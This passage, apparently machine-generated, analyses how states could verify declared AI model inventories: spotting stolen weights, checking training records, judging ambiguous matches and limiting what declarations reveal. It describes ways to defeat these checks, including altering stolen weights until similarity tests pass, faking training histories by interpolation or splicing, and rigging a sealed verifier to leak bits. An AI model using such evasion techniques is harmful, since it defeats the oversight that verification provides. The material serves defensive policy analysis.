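Changing a single weight defeats a hash comparison, so B would probably fine-tune or otherwise alter the model before listing it. *LiteGuard* considers a thief who disguises the model without reducing its performance. To recognize an altered model, the trusted body would need similarity tests. The strongest tests read the weights, so both states would have to let a trusted computer read at least a sample of each model's weights.

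Running such a test on every pair of models would create many chances for error. If ten states list 100 models each, there are 450,000 pairs of models from different states. A test that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000 would raise 45 false alarms. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%, which would mean about 12,600 false alarms. The real rate is probably far lower, since unrelated weights barely resemble each other, but it would have to be measured on many thousands of pairs before states could rely on the test.

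Some true matches would also have innocent explanations. If A and B had both fine-tuned the same published model, their versions would resemble each other, so the trusted body would need to compare both with published models before it asked any questions.

Because B holds A's weights, it can also keep altering its copy and running the similarity test privately until the score looks harmless. Heavier changes would take more computing power and might make the model worse, but nobody has shown how much worse. Sampling weights that B can't predict would make this harder, and if sealed copies were kept for later tests, B could never be sure its disguise would last.

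### Asking for training records

The other remedy, which doesn't involve A, is to ask B for proof if it says it trained the model. Baker and colleagues include this in their checks on declared inference, requiring any model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. B would have to supply a training transcript like those in Shavit's scheme, and the verifier would rerun randomly chosen segments of it. Scher and Thiergart add a check that the weights at the end of the verified run have the same hash as the weights on B's chips, which ties the history to the model in use.

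A thief that took only the finished file has none of these records. It would have to work backwards from the weights to a training history that could have produced them. Shavit thinks it plausible that this would be very difficult, but nobody has proved it. Baker and colleagues discuss several tricks that B might try:

- It could submit code that looks like training but simply copies in the finished weights, which it has hidden in the training data.
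- It could start from a random model, push it step by step towards the stolen one, and present the points along the way as intermediate versions.
- It could splice together records from different training runs.

The verifier can make each of these harder. It can require B to start from random weights and feed in the data in a random order, and check that B chose neither. It can test whether each intermediate version has memorized the data it was most recently trained on, as a model in training normally does. It can also look for sudden jumps in the weights.

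Splices need a different kind of check, because the records on either side of the join are genuine. If only one of 10,000 stretches in the history contains a false join, rerunning 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore favour tests that take little compute, so that the verifier can apply them to every stretch. They warn that researchers have done only limited experiments on any of these defences. The rule about random order also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is now common in the later stages of training.

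B may find it harder to fake a development team than to fake records. A model that B really trained should have a team behind it, and Baker and colleagues expect researchers who worked on a declared model to notice if its stated origin was false. Inspectors could ask B to name the team and then question its members separately about design choices, failed runs and bugs. Hiding a stolen model requires a handful of people to keep quiet, but passing it off as B's own requires people who can describe work they never did.

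An inventory that relies on training records still depends on training-run verification. To believe B's training history, the verifier must also believe that B had enough free chips at the time. B's claim would fail if its accounts showed all its chips serving customers throughout the months of the claimed run. The verifier could check this only if it had monitored the chips during those months or could trust records from then. This is a narrower task than searching for secret training, because it starts with one model and a claimed date, but the verifier would need much the same transcripts and chip counts.

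Older models are a problem for this approach because many developers won't have kept full records of runs that finished before the agreement, and no inspector monitored those runs. The agreement could accept such models without records if states listed them by a deadline. But B could steal a model from A before the deadline and list it among its own older models, and only a comparison with A's inventory would expose the theft.

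### What a match proves

Suppose state A registered a model in March and state B listed one with the same weights in September. The dates show that A committed to the model first, but not how B got it. B's intelligence service may have stolen it, or a company in B may have done so without telling the government. The developer in A may have licensed it to B without A's government knowing. Somebody may have leaked the weights online, where B downloaded them. Both states may have obtained the model from a third state.

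If A can use training records to show how the weights developed and B can't, then A very probably made the model. But the records don't show how a copy got from A to B.

An agreement could avoid this difficulty by penalising false entries rather than theft. If B claimed to have trained the model and the evidence shows that A did, B's entry is false however B got the weights. The verifier would not have to prove espionage, which A might be unable to do without exposing its own sources. A licensee would be safe as long as it declared its licence, and it could produce the contract as proof. A state that downloaded a leaked model could say so.

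The verifier also has to consider whether A is telling the truth. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines accusers who lie. In the schemes it examines, an owner prepares inputs that its model answers in an unusual way and commits to them on a recorded date. If the owner later accuses someone of theft, a judge checks that both models give those answers, and that the owner's commitment is valid and older than any from the suspect.

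A dishonest accuser can satisfy all four. Slightly doctored images often fool many image-recognition models in the same way, even when the models were trained independently. The accuser registers a set of these images as evidence, waits for a rival to release a model, and then claims that the rival copied its model. The accuser does not need to know anything about the rival's model, which may not even exist when the images are registered. Liu and colleagues tried this on several well-known schemes and succeeded against all of them. It also worked with Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* reports a similar weakness in fingerprinting methods.

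These experiments show that the verifier, rather than the accuser, should choose the evidence. They compared the answers of image classifiers, so they don't show that anyone could fake a match between the weights of two language models.

The verifier's threshold for a match also matters. The verifier could measure how closely independently trained models resemble A's and set the threshold just above that. It would then miss few altered copies, but it might wrongly flag some independently trained models. Or it could make altered copies of A's model and set the threshold at the lowest score among them. This protects independently trained models, but a thief could get its copy below the threshold with a little more work. Liu and colleagues think an average of the two thresholds is the most sensible choice in practice. The judge has to fix the threshold before hearing any claim and apply it to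 everyone.

In these schemes the judge only has to query the suspect's model, and the suspect need not know about the test. If B offers the model to the public, the verifier could run a first check quietly and avoid a diplomatic dispute over a false alarm. B would have to grant access to a model it uses only internally, so it would know about the test.

### Victims outside the agreement

Comparing inventories can't reveal a theft if the victim has no inventory. If B steals a model from a company in a state that hasn't signed the agreement, the trusted body has no entry to match it against. The allowlist would still expose the model if B ran it on monitored chips without listing it, and a demand for training records would expose it if B claimed to have made it.

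The agreement could let companies register their models even if their governments had not signed. Submitting a hash would cost almost nothing and reveal almost nothing. To find altered copies, the trusted body would also need a sample of the weights, which some companies would be reluctant to provide. But they would have good reason to, since a match might alert them to a theft they had not detected.

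B could also evade the checks by passing the stolen weights to a friendly state outside the agreement, which would run the model and send back the answers. Because the model would never run on B's chips, B's inventory would accurately list what it ran at home. Baker and colleagues warn that a state outside an agreement could similarly rent computing power to a member. Requiring members to declare the models they use remotely would make this a violation, but the verifier would be unlikely to detect it. Baker and colleagues propose bringing in every state that hosts a large amount of AI computing power and using export controls to keep the chips in cooperative states.

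### Findings too ambiguous to act on

Many findings would fall short of a clear match. A similarity score might lie between those of known copies and those of unrelated models, or a rerun might fail to reproduce an answer. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a stray particle that flips a bit in a chip's memory, and the verifier can't tell which from the mismatch alone. A verifier that accepts every claim of malfunction gives cheats little to fear, while one that treats every fault as a violation will soon destroy the agreement with false alarms. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

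This problem is worse because theft is rare. Suppose one listed model in 1,000 is stolen, and a test catches 90% of stolen models but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Only about 8% of the models it flags would be stolen. Requiring a second test of the same quality to agree would raise that to about 89%, but only if the two tests failed for unrelated reasons. If both mistook a shared published parent for evidence of theft, the second test would add little.

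Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. Applied to a suspicious entry in an inventory, they might go as follows:

1. The verifier asks B to explain, preferably through a permanent commission of experts like those that earlier arms control treaties set up.
2. It samples more of the model's weights, reruns more of the claimed training and questions more of the people involved.
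3. Both sides agree to let people, rather than only automated tests, examine B's records.
4. In an extreme case, B shuts down some or all of its AI clusters while the investigation continues.
5. Other parties impose a partial penalty, so that B can't gain from a series of violations that are each too ambiguous to prove.

B could offer to pause only the disputed model instead of agreeing to a general shutdown. The verifier could check this with the same recomputation and accounting it used before. But the pause would not stop a copy on hidden chips.

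Cankaya wants the parties to settle the procedure in advance and ensure that it always ends in a finding of either error or malice. But if B's records are incomplete and the weights match only partly, the evidence may never settle the question. According to the War on the Rocks article *When the world's at stake*, measures that limit what inspectors see leave some doubt, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more assurance. In A, they could present an unexplained partial match as proof that B was cheating. A deadline for the investigation and an agreed default, such as removing the disputed model from B's list, would at least keep the dispute from lasting until the model was obsolete.

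### Preventing theft instead of detecting it

Scher and Thiergart emphasize prevention more. They would keep the weights inside a few closely watched sites, and they write that strong security "may be the only chance to monitor inference". On that view, the approach depends on preventing theft rather than detecting it.

Models need protection from the government hosting the data centre as well as from foreign spies, because that government could copy its own company's model to a secret site. To a verifier, this would look the same as theft, since a listed model would be running at an unlisted site. Scher and Thiergart therefore want security that holds even against the host state, and suggest that states might collaborate on it and monitor it continuously.

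That standard is a long way off. Rinberg and colleagues use a scale of five security levels. Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 can stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 might stop most of their top-priority ones. They present their method for slowing leaks as a step from level 3 to level 4 and a basis for level 5. Scher and Thiergart warn that security that can withstand the most capable states could take many years, and they list it among the measures that governments must start early.

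Every model also has to stay secure for as long as it matters, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Suppose ten leading models each have a 5% chance of being stolen in any year. The chance that all ten stay secure for two years is about 36%. A promise that the verifier knows of every copy would therefore probably fail in that time, even though each model is fairly safe.

An inventory can still work after an undetected theft if it is meant to establish only that no unlisted model runs on monitored chips and that no state has lied about where a listed model came from. The thief would have to keep the stolen copy on hidden chips, where it could use the model only on a small scale unless it was willing to hide a large cluster. Preventing theft matters most for stopping this hidden use.

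Scher and Thiergart write that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least for a time, if export controls preserved its lead and very strong security kept its models from leaking. It could then govern frontier AI through domestic law. There would be few thefts for an inventory to detect, but the inventory could still be useful to a rival that wanted evidence that the United States wasn't running secret copies of its own models.

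## What would a state reveal by declaring its models?

An inventory that lets a rival check on a state also helps the rival's spies. They could learn from it that a secret model exists, how much hardware the model needs, which buildings hold it and who uses it. A state can hide much of this while a verifier checks its declared work, but ruling out undeclared work takes more detailed information, which is harder to hide.

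### What a rival learns from each part

| Part of the declaration | What a rival could learn | What might limit the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Number and dates of entries | That an unreleased model exists, and how often its developer finishes a new one | Dummy entries, and submission on fixed dates |
| Size | How many chips each copy needs, and roughly what training it took | Declaring a range |
| Origin and parent models | Whether the state depends on a foreign or published model | Revealing them only if a test finds a match |
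| Sites | Where to send spies or aim an attack | Revealing a site only when inspectors choose it |
| Uses and settings | Which agencies use the model, and for what | Leaving out uses that no rule restricts |

A rival that saw the entry for an unreleased model could estimate how far it lagged behind the declaring state, and might decide the model was worth stealing. The model's size would also help the rival estimate how many copies the state could run. If state A declared a trillion-weight model that fits on eight chips, and the rival knew A had 100,000 such chips, it could calculate that A had room for up to 12,500 copies.

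Some of this may be less sensitive than governments assume. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that leading US and Chinese companies probably already understand most industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. They make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. On that reasoning, declaring the size of an ordinary model would give competitors little useful information, but declaring an unusually small model that performs as well as much larger ones could give away a discovery.

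### How a list of sites could guide thieves

An inventory that lists where a model's weights are stored could help another state steal them. Suppose state A keeps its best model at one heavily guarded data centre and four smaller ones. State B needs only one copy, and the inventory would let its spies target the least secure site without first having to find out which buildings hold the weights. The inventory could therefore contribute to the thefts it is meant to expose. The risk is smaller if A keeps the weights at only one or two very secure sites.

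A commitment lets A fix its list of sites in advance and reveal each entry only when inspectors ask for it. Committing to the weights with a plain hash is risky, because if B's spies steal a file, B can hash it and check A's inventory to learn whether it is the current version or a decoy. A could prevent this by adding a secret random number before hashing, but then identical files in two states' inventories would have different hashes, and comparing the hashes could not reveal a theft. A trusted body that knew the random numbers could still make the comparison, but A would then depend on that body to keep them secret.

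A neutral body that held every state's entries would also be an obvious target for spies. States could reduce the damage from a break-in by keeping the details at home and giving the body only hashes of them. To examine the details, the body would then have to bring its computers to where each state keeps them.

In air-gapped checking, a sealed computer at the operator's site reports only a pass or a fail. If each result carries one bit and the verifier runs 300 checks a day, smuggling out a one-terabyte model through the results would take about 73 million years. But strategic facts take up much less data than weights. A rigged computer could reveal whether A's newest model has more than ten trillion weights, which is a single bit, by failing one check on purpose. Cankaya's draft requires both sides' computers to agree, which would make that trick easy to notice.

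### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and every visit was also a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

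Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies the lesson to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He describes a loop:

1. A fears that inspectors will learn too much, so it limits what they can see.
2. B becomes less certain that A is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in B use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
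4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes A more afraid of spying.

Better analysis doesn't necessarily reduce what a state reveals, because AI tools that can find a violation in less data can also extract more secrets from that data. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips fail. The other side can also store the data and analyse it again with the tools available ten years later.

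Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity does muffle the shock, and opponents of a nuclear test ban seized on this as a way to cheat. They assumed it would work well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, with some critics presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is worthless.

Daley argues from history and reasoning rather than measurements, and he assumes that both states would rather have warning of each other's progress than keep their own progress secret. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join. As an example of doubt that shrank, he cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. The later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty used their ideas. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds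 of joint testing.

### Does the argument apply to inventories?

Checks for undeclared work would reveal the most, because finding one hidden server takes far more precise records than finding a secret training run. The verifier would learn a good deal from such records about when the operator's chips are busy and what they are doing.

The concern that monitoring reveals too much is weaker for checks on declared models. Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means that a monitoring channel should release only the answer to the compliance question, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the verifier collected and kept. He considers it unproven that monitoring of AI data centres could achieve this against a state. But a sealed computer can answer yes or no to the question "is this the declared model?"

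A large training run uses so many chips and so much power that a rival may already know about it. A finished model leaves no such trace, so its entry in the inventory may be the rival's only evidence that it exists.

States negotiating an inventory would also have to agree how many chip-hours could go unexplained and how many surprise inspections each side could demand. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. They settled in 1963 by leaving out underground tests. If states settled an inventory the same way, they would leave out stored model files and small deployments, which are the hardest to verify. A state that had stolen a model could then keep it and use it on a small scale without breaking the agreement.

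### Military and intelligence models

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to keep their models off a declared inventory, and they are also the most likely users of a stolen model. If an agreement exempts them, a state could run a stolen model at an exempt site without having to account for it.

Scher and Thiergart advise states to keep AI data centres apart from military sites. Inspectors could then enter a data centre without seeing anything else the host wants to hide. This would take some rebuilding, since a single cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. Daley warns that a monitor at such a cluster could learn which facilities support national-security work.

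If the armed forces ran their own data centres and inspectors never entered them, military secrets would be better protected, but a state would have a lawful place to keep stolen models off the inventory. An agreement could limit this risk by exempting a fixed number of chips and letting the verifier confirm the number, though even a small exemption could leave room for many copies. Agencies could also submit hashes of their models to the trusted body without declaring sites or uses. A state could still leave out stolen models, but the body could recognise a stolen military model if another state declared an exact copy.

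In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) A model inventory couldn't check such a rule, because the rule concerns decisions, and a model's weights don't show whether an officer approved an attack.

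### Abuse and concentration of power

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate information and power in a few hands. They suggest several guardrails, which fit an inventory unevenly:

- **Protect confidentiality.** The verifier would use methods that test a claim without revealing the models, data or code behind it.
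- **Limit the scope to large-scale computing.** This leaves small companies, universities and home users alone. An inventory meant to find a stolen model on a single server pushes against this limit, and could end in monitoring of ordinary computers.
- **Vet the monitoring devices.** Both sides would examine network taps and sensors closely and restrict what they can do.
- **Share control over enforcement.** Where the same mechanism both checks and enforces a rule, several parties should have to approve any enforcement.

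The last guardrail matters most for an allowlist built into chips, since whoever controls the list decides which models anyone may run. A government could use it to shut down a rival's models or those of its own critics. Established companies could use the approval process to keep out newcomers, and Fist and colleagues make it a condition of their proposals that the rules not concentrate power in a few companies. Better lie detectors might make staff interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues note that governments could abuse them.

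### Where governments stood in November 2026

The United States and China were discussing AI but were not publicly discussing model inventories. In May 2026, after Trump's state visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, the White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

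Bessent described its aims before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and opening a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents. A state could perhaps use that channel to report a stolen model, though it's unclear from the published aims whether theft counts as an incident.

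After the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes an international inspectorate hard to imagine under his administration.

Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which quotes China's state news agency. His reported remarks on AI don't mention inspections, declarations or any other form of verification. The Chinese government already requires some companies to file their algorithms with its own regulator, but showing Washington a list of its models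 would be very different.

The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to checking what companies do. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page text saying they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits, including outside auditors. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official argues that the accord binds nobody, partly because of the words "believe" and "should". The official had negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government, and by law those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. An outside auditor would probably want a list of the models a company runs, but nothing in the accord obliges the company to provide one.

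Other American measures would give the government some information about models, mostly in confidence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 and described by Fist and colleagues, would have developers send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI. It had not published the framework by September, when *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), an open letter from the advocacy group ARI, asked Trump to release it. If the government won't show the public its review rules, it is unlikely to give a rival a list of its models.

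None of these statements, as reported, mentions states declaring models to each other.

### Should governments fund verification now?

Fist and colleagues list verification among seven areas where the United States should act now, because it could make agreements possible between parties that distrust each other. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the drawbacks. But they argue that verification research is cheap and useful even if nobody ever signs an agreement, and that a government that waits for a crisis may find that the tools don't exist. Baker and colleagues also think that pilot programmes and attempts to break the technology will determine how many tested options states have when they need them.

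Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* makes a similar case, but Amodo builds verification hardware and would benefit from the funding. One of the paper's example claims for verification is that the model running on certain chips is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, which is very close to an inventory check. Amodo is building a pilot system for recomputation and network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200s.

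NIPP, an American defence policy institute, disputes the whole approach, arguing that counting and capping suits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. That is a good objection to treating the number of models a state holds as a measure of its strength. It is a weaker objection to an inventory designed to expose stolen copies, which doesn't need to cap anything.

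Daley's loop is a reason to spend some of the money on measuring leaks. A more sensitive detector may make an agreement harder to reach if nobody knows what else it reveals. He wants tests of how much each method reveals when the verifier repeats its questions or combines the answers with other data. He cites early work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, though not against a state.

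Independent testing has begun on a small scale. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat those methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. It could test an inventory by running an undeclared model on one of the servers and checking whether it is detected.
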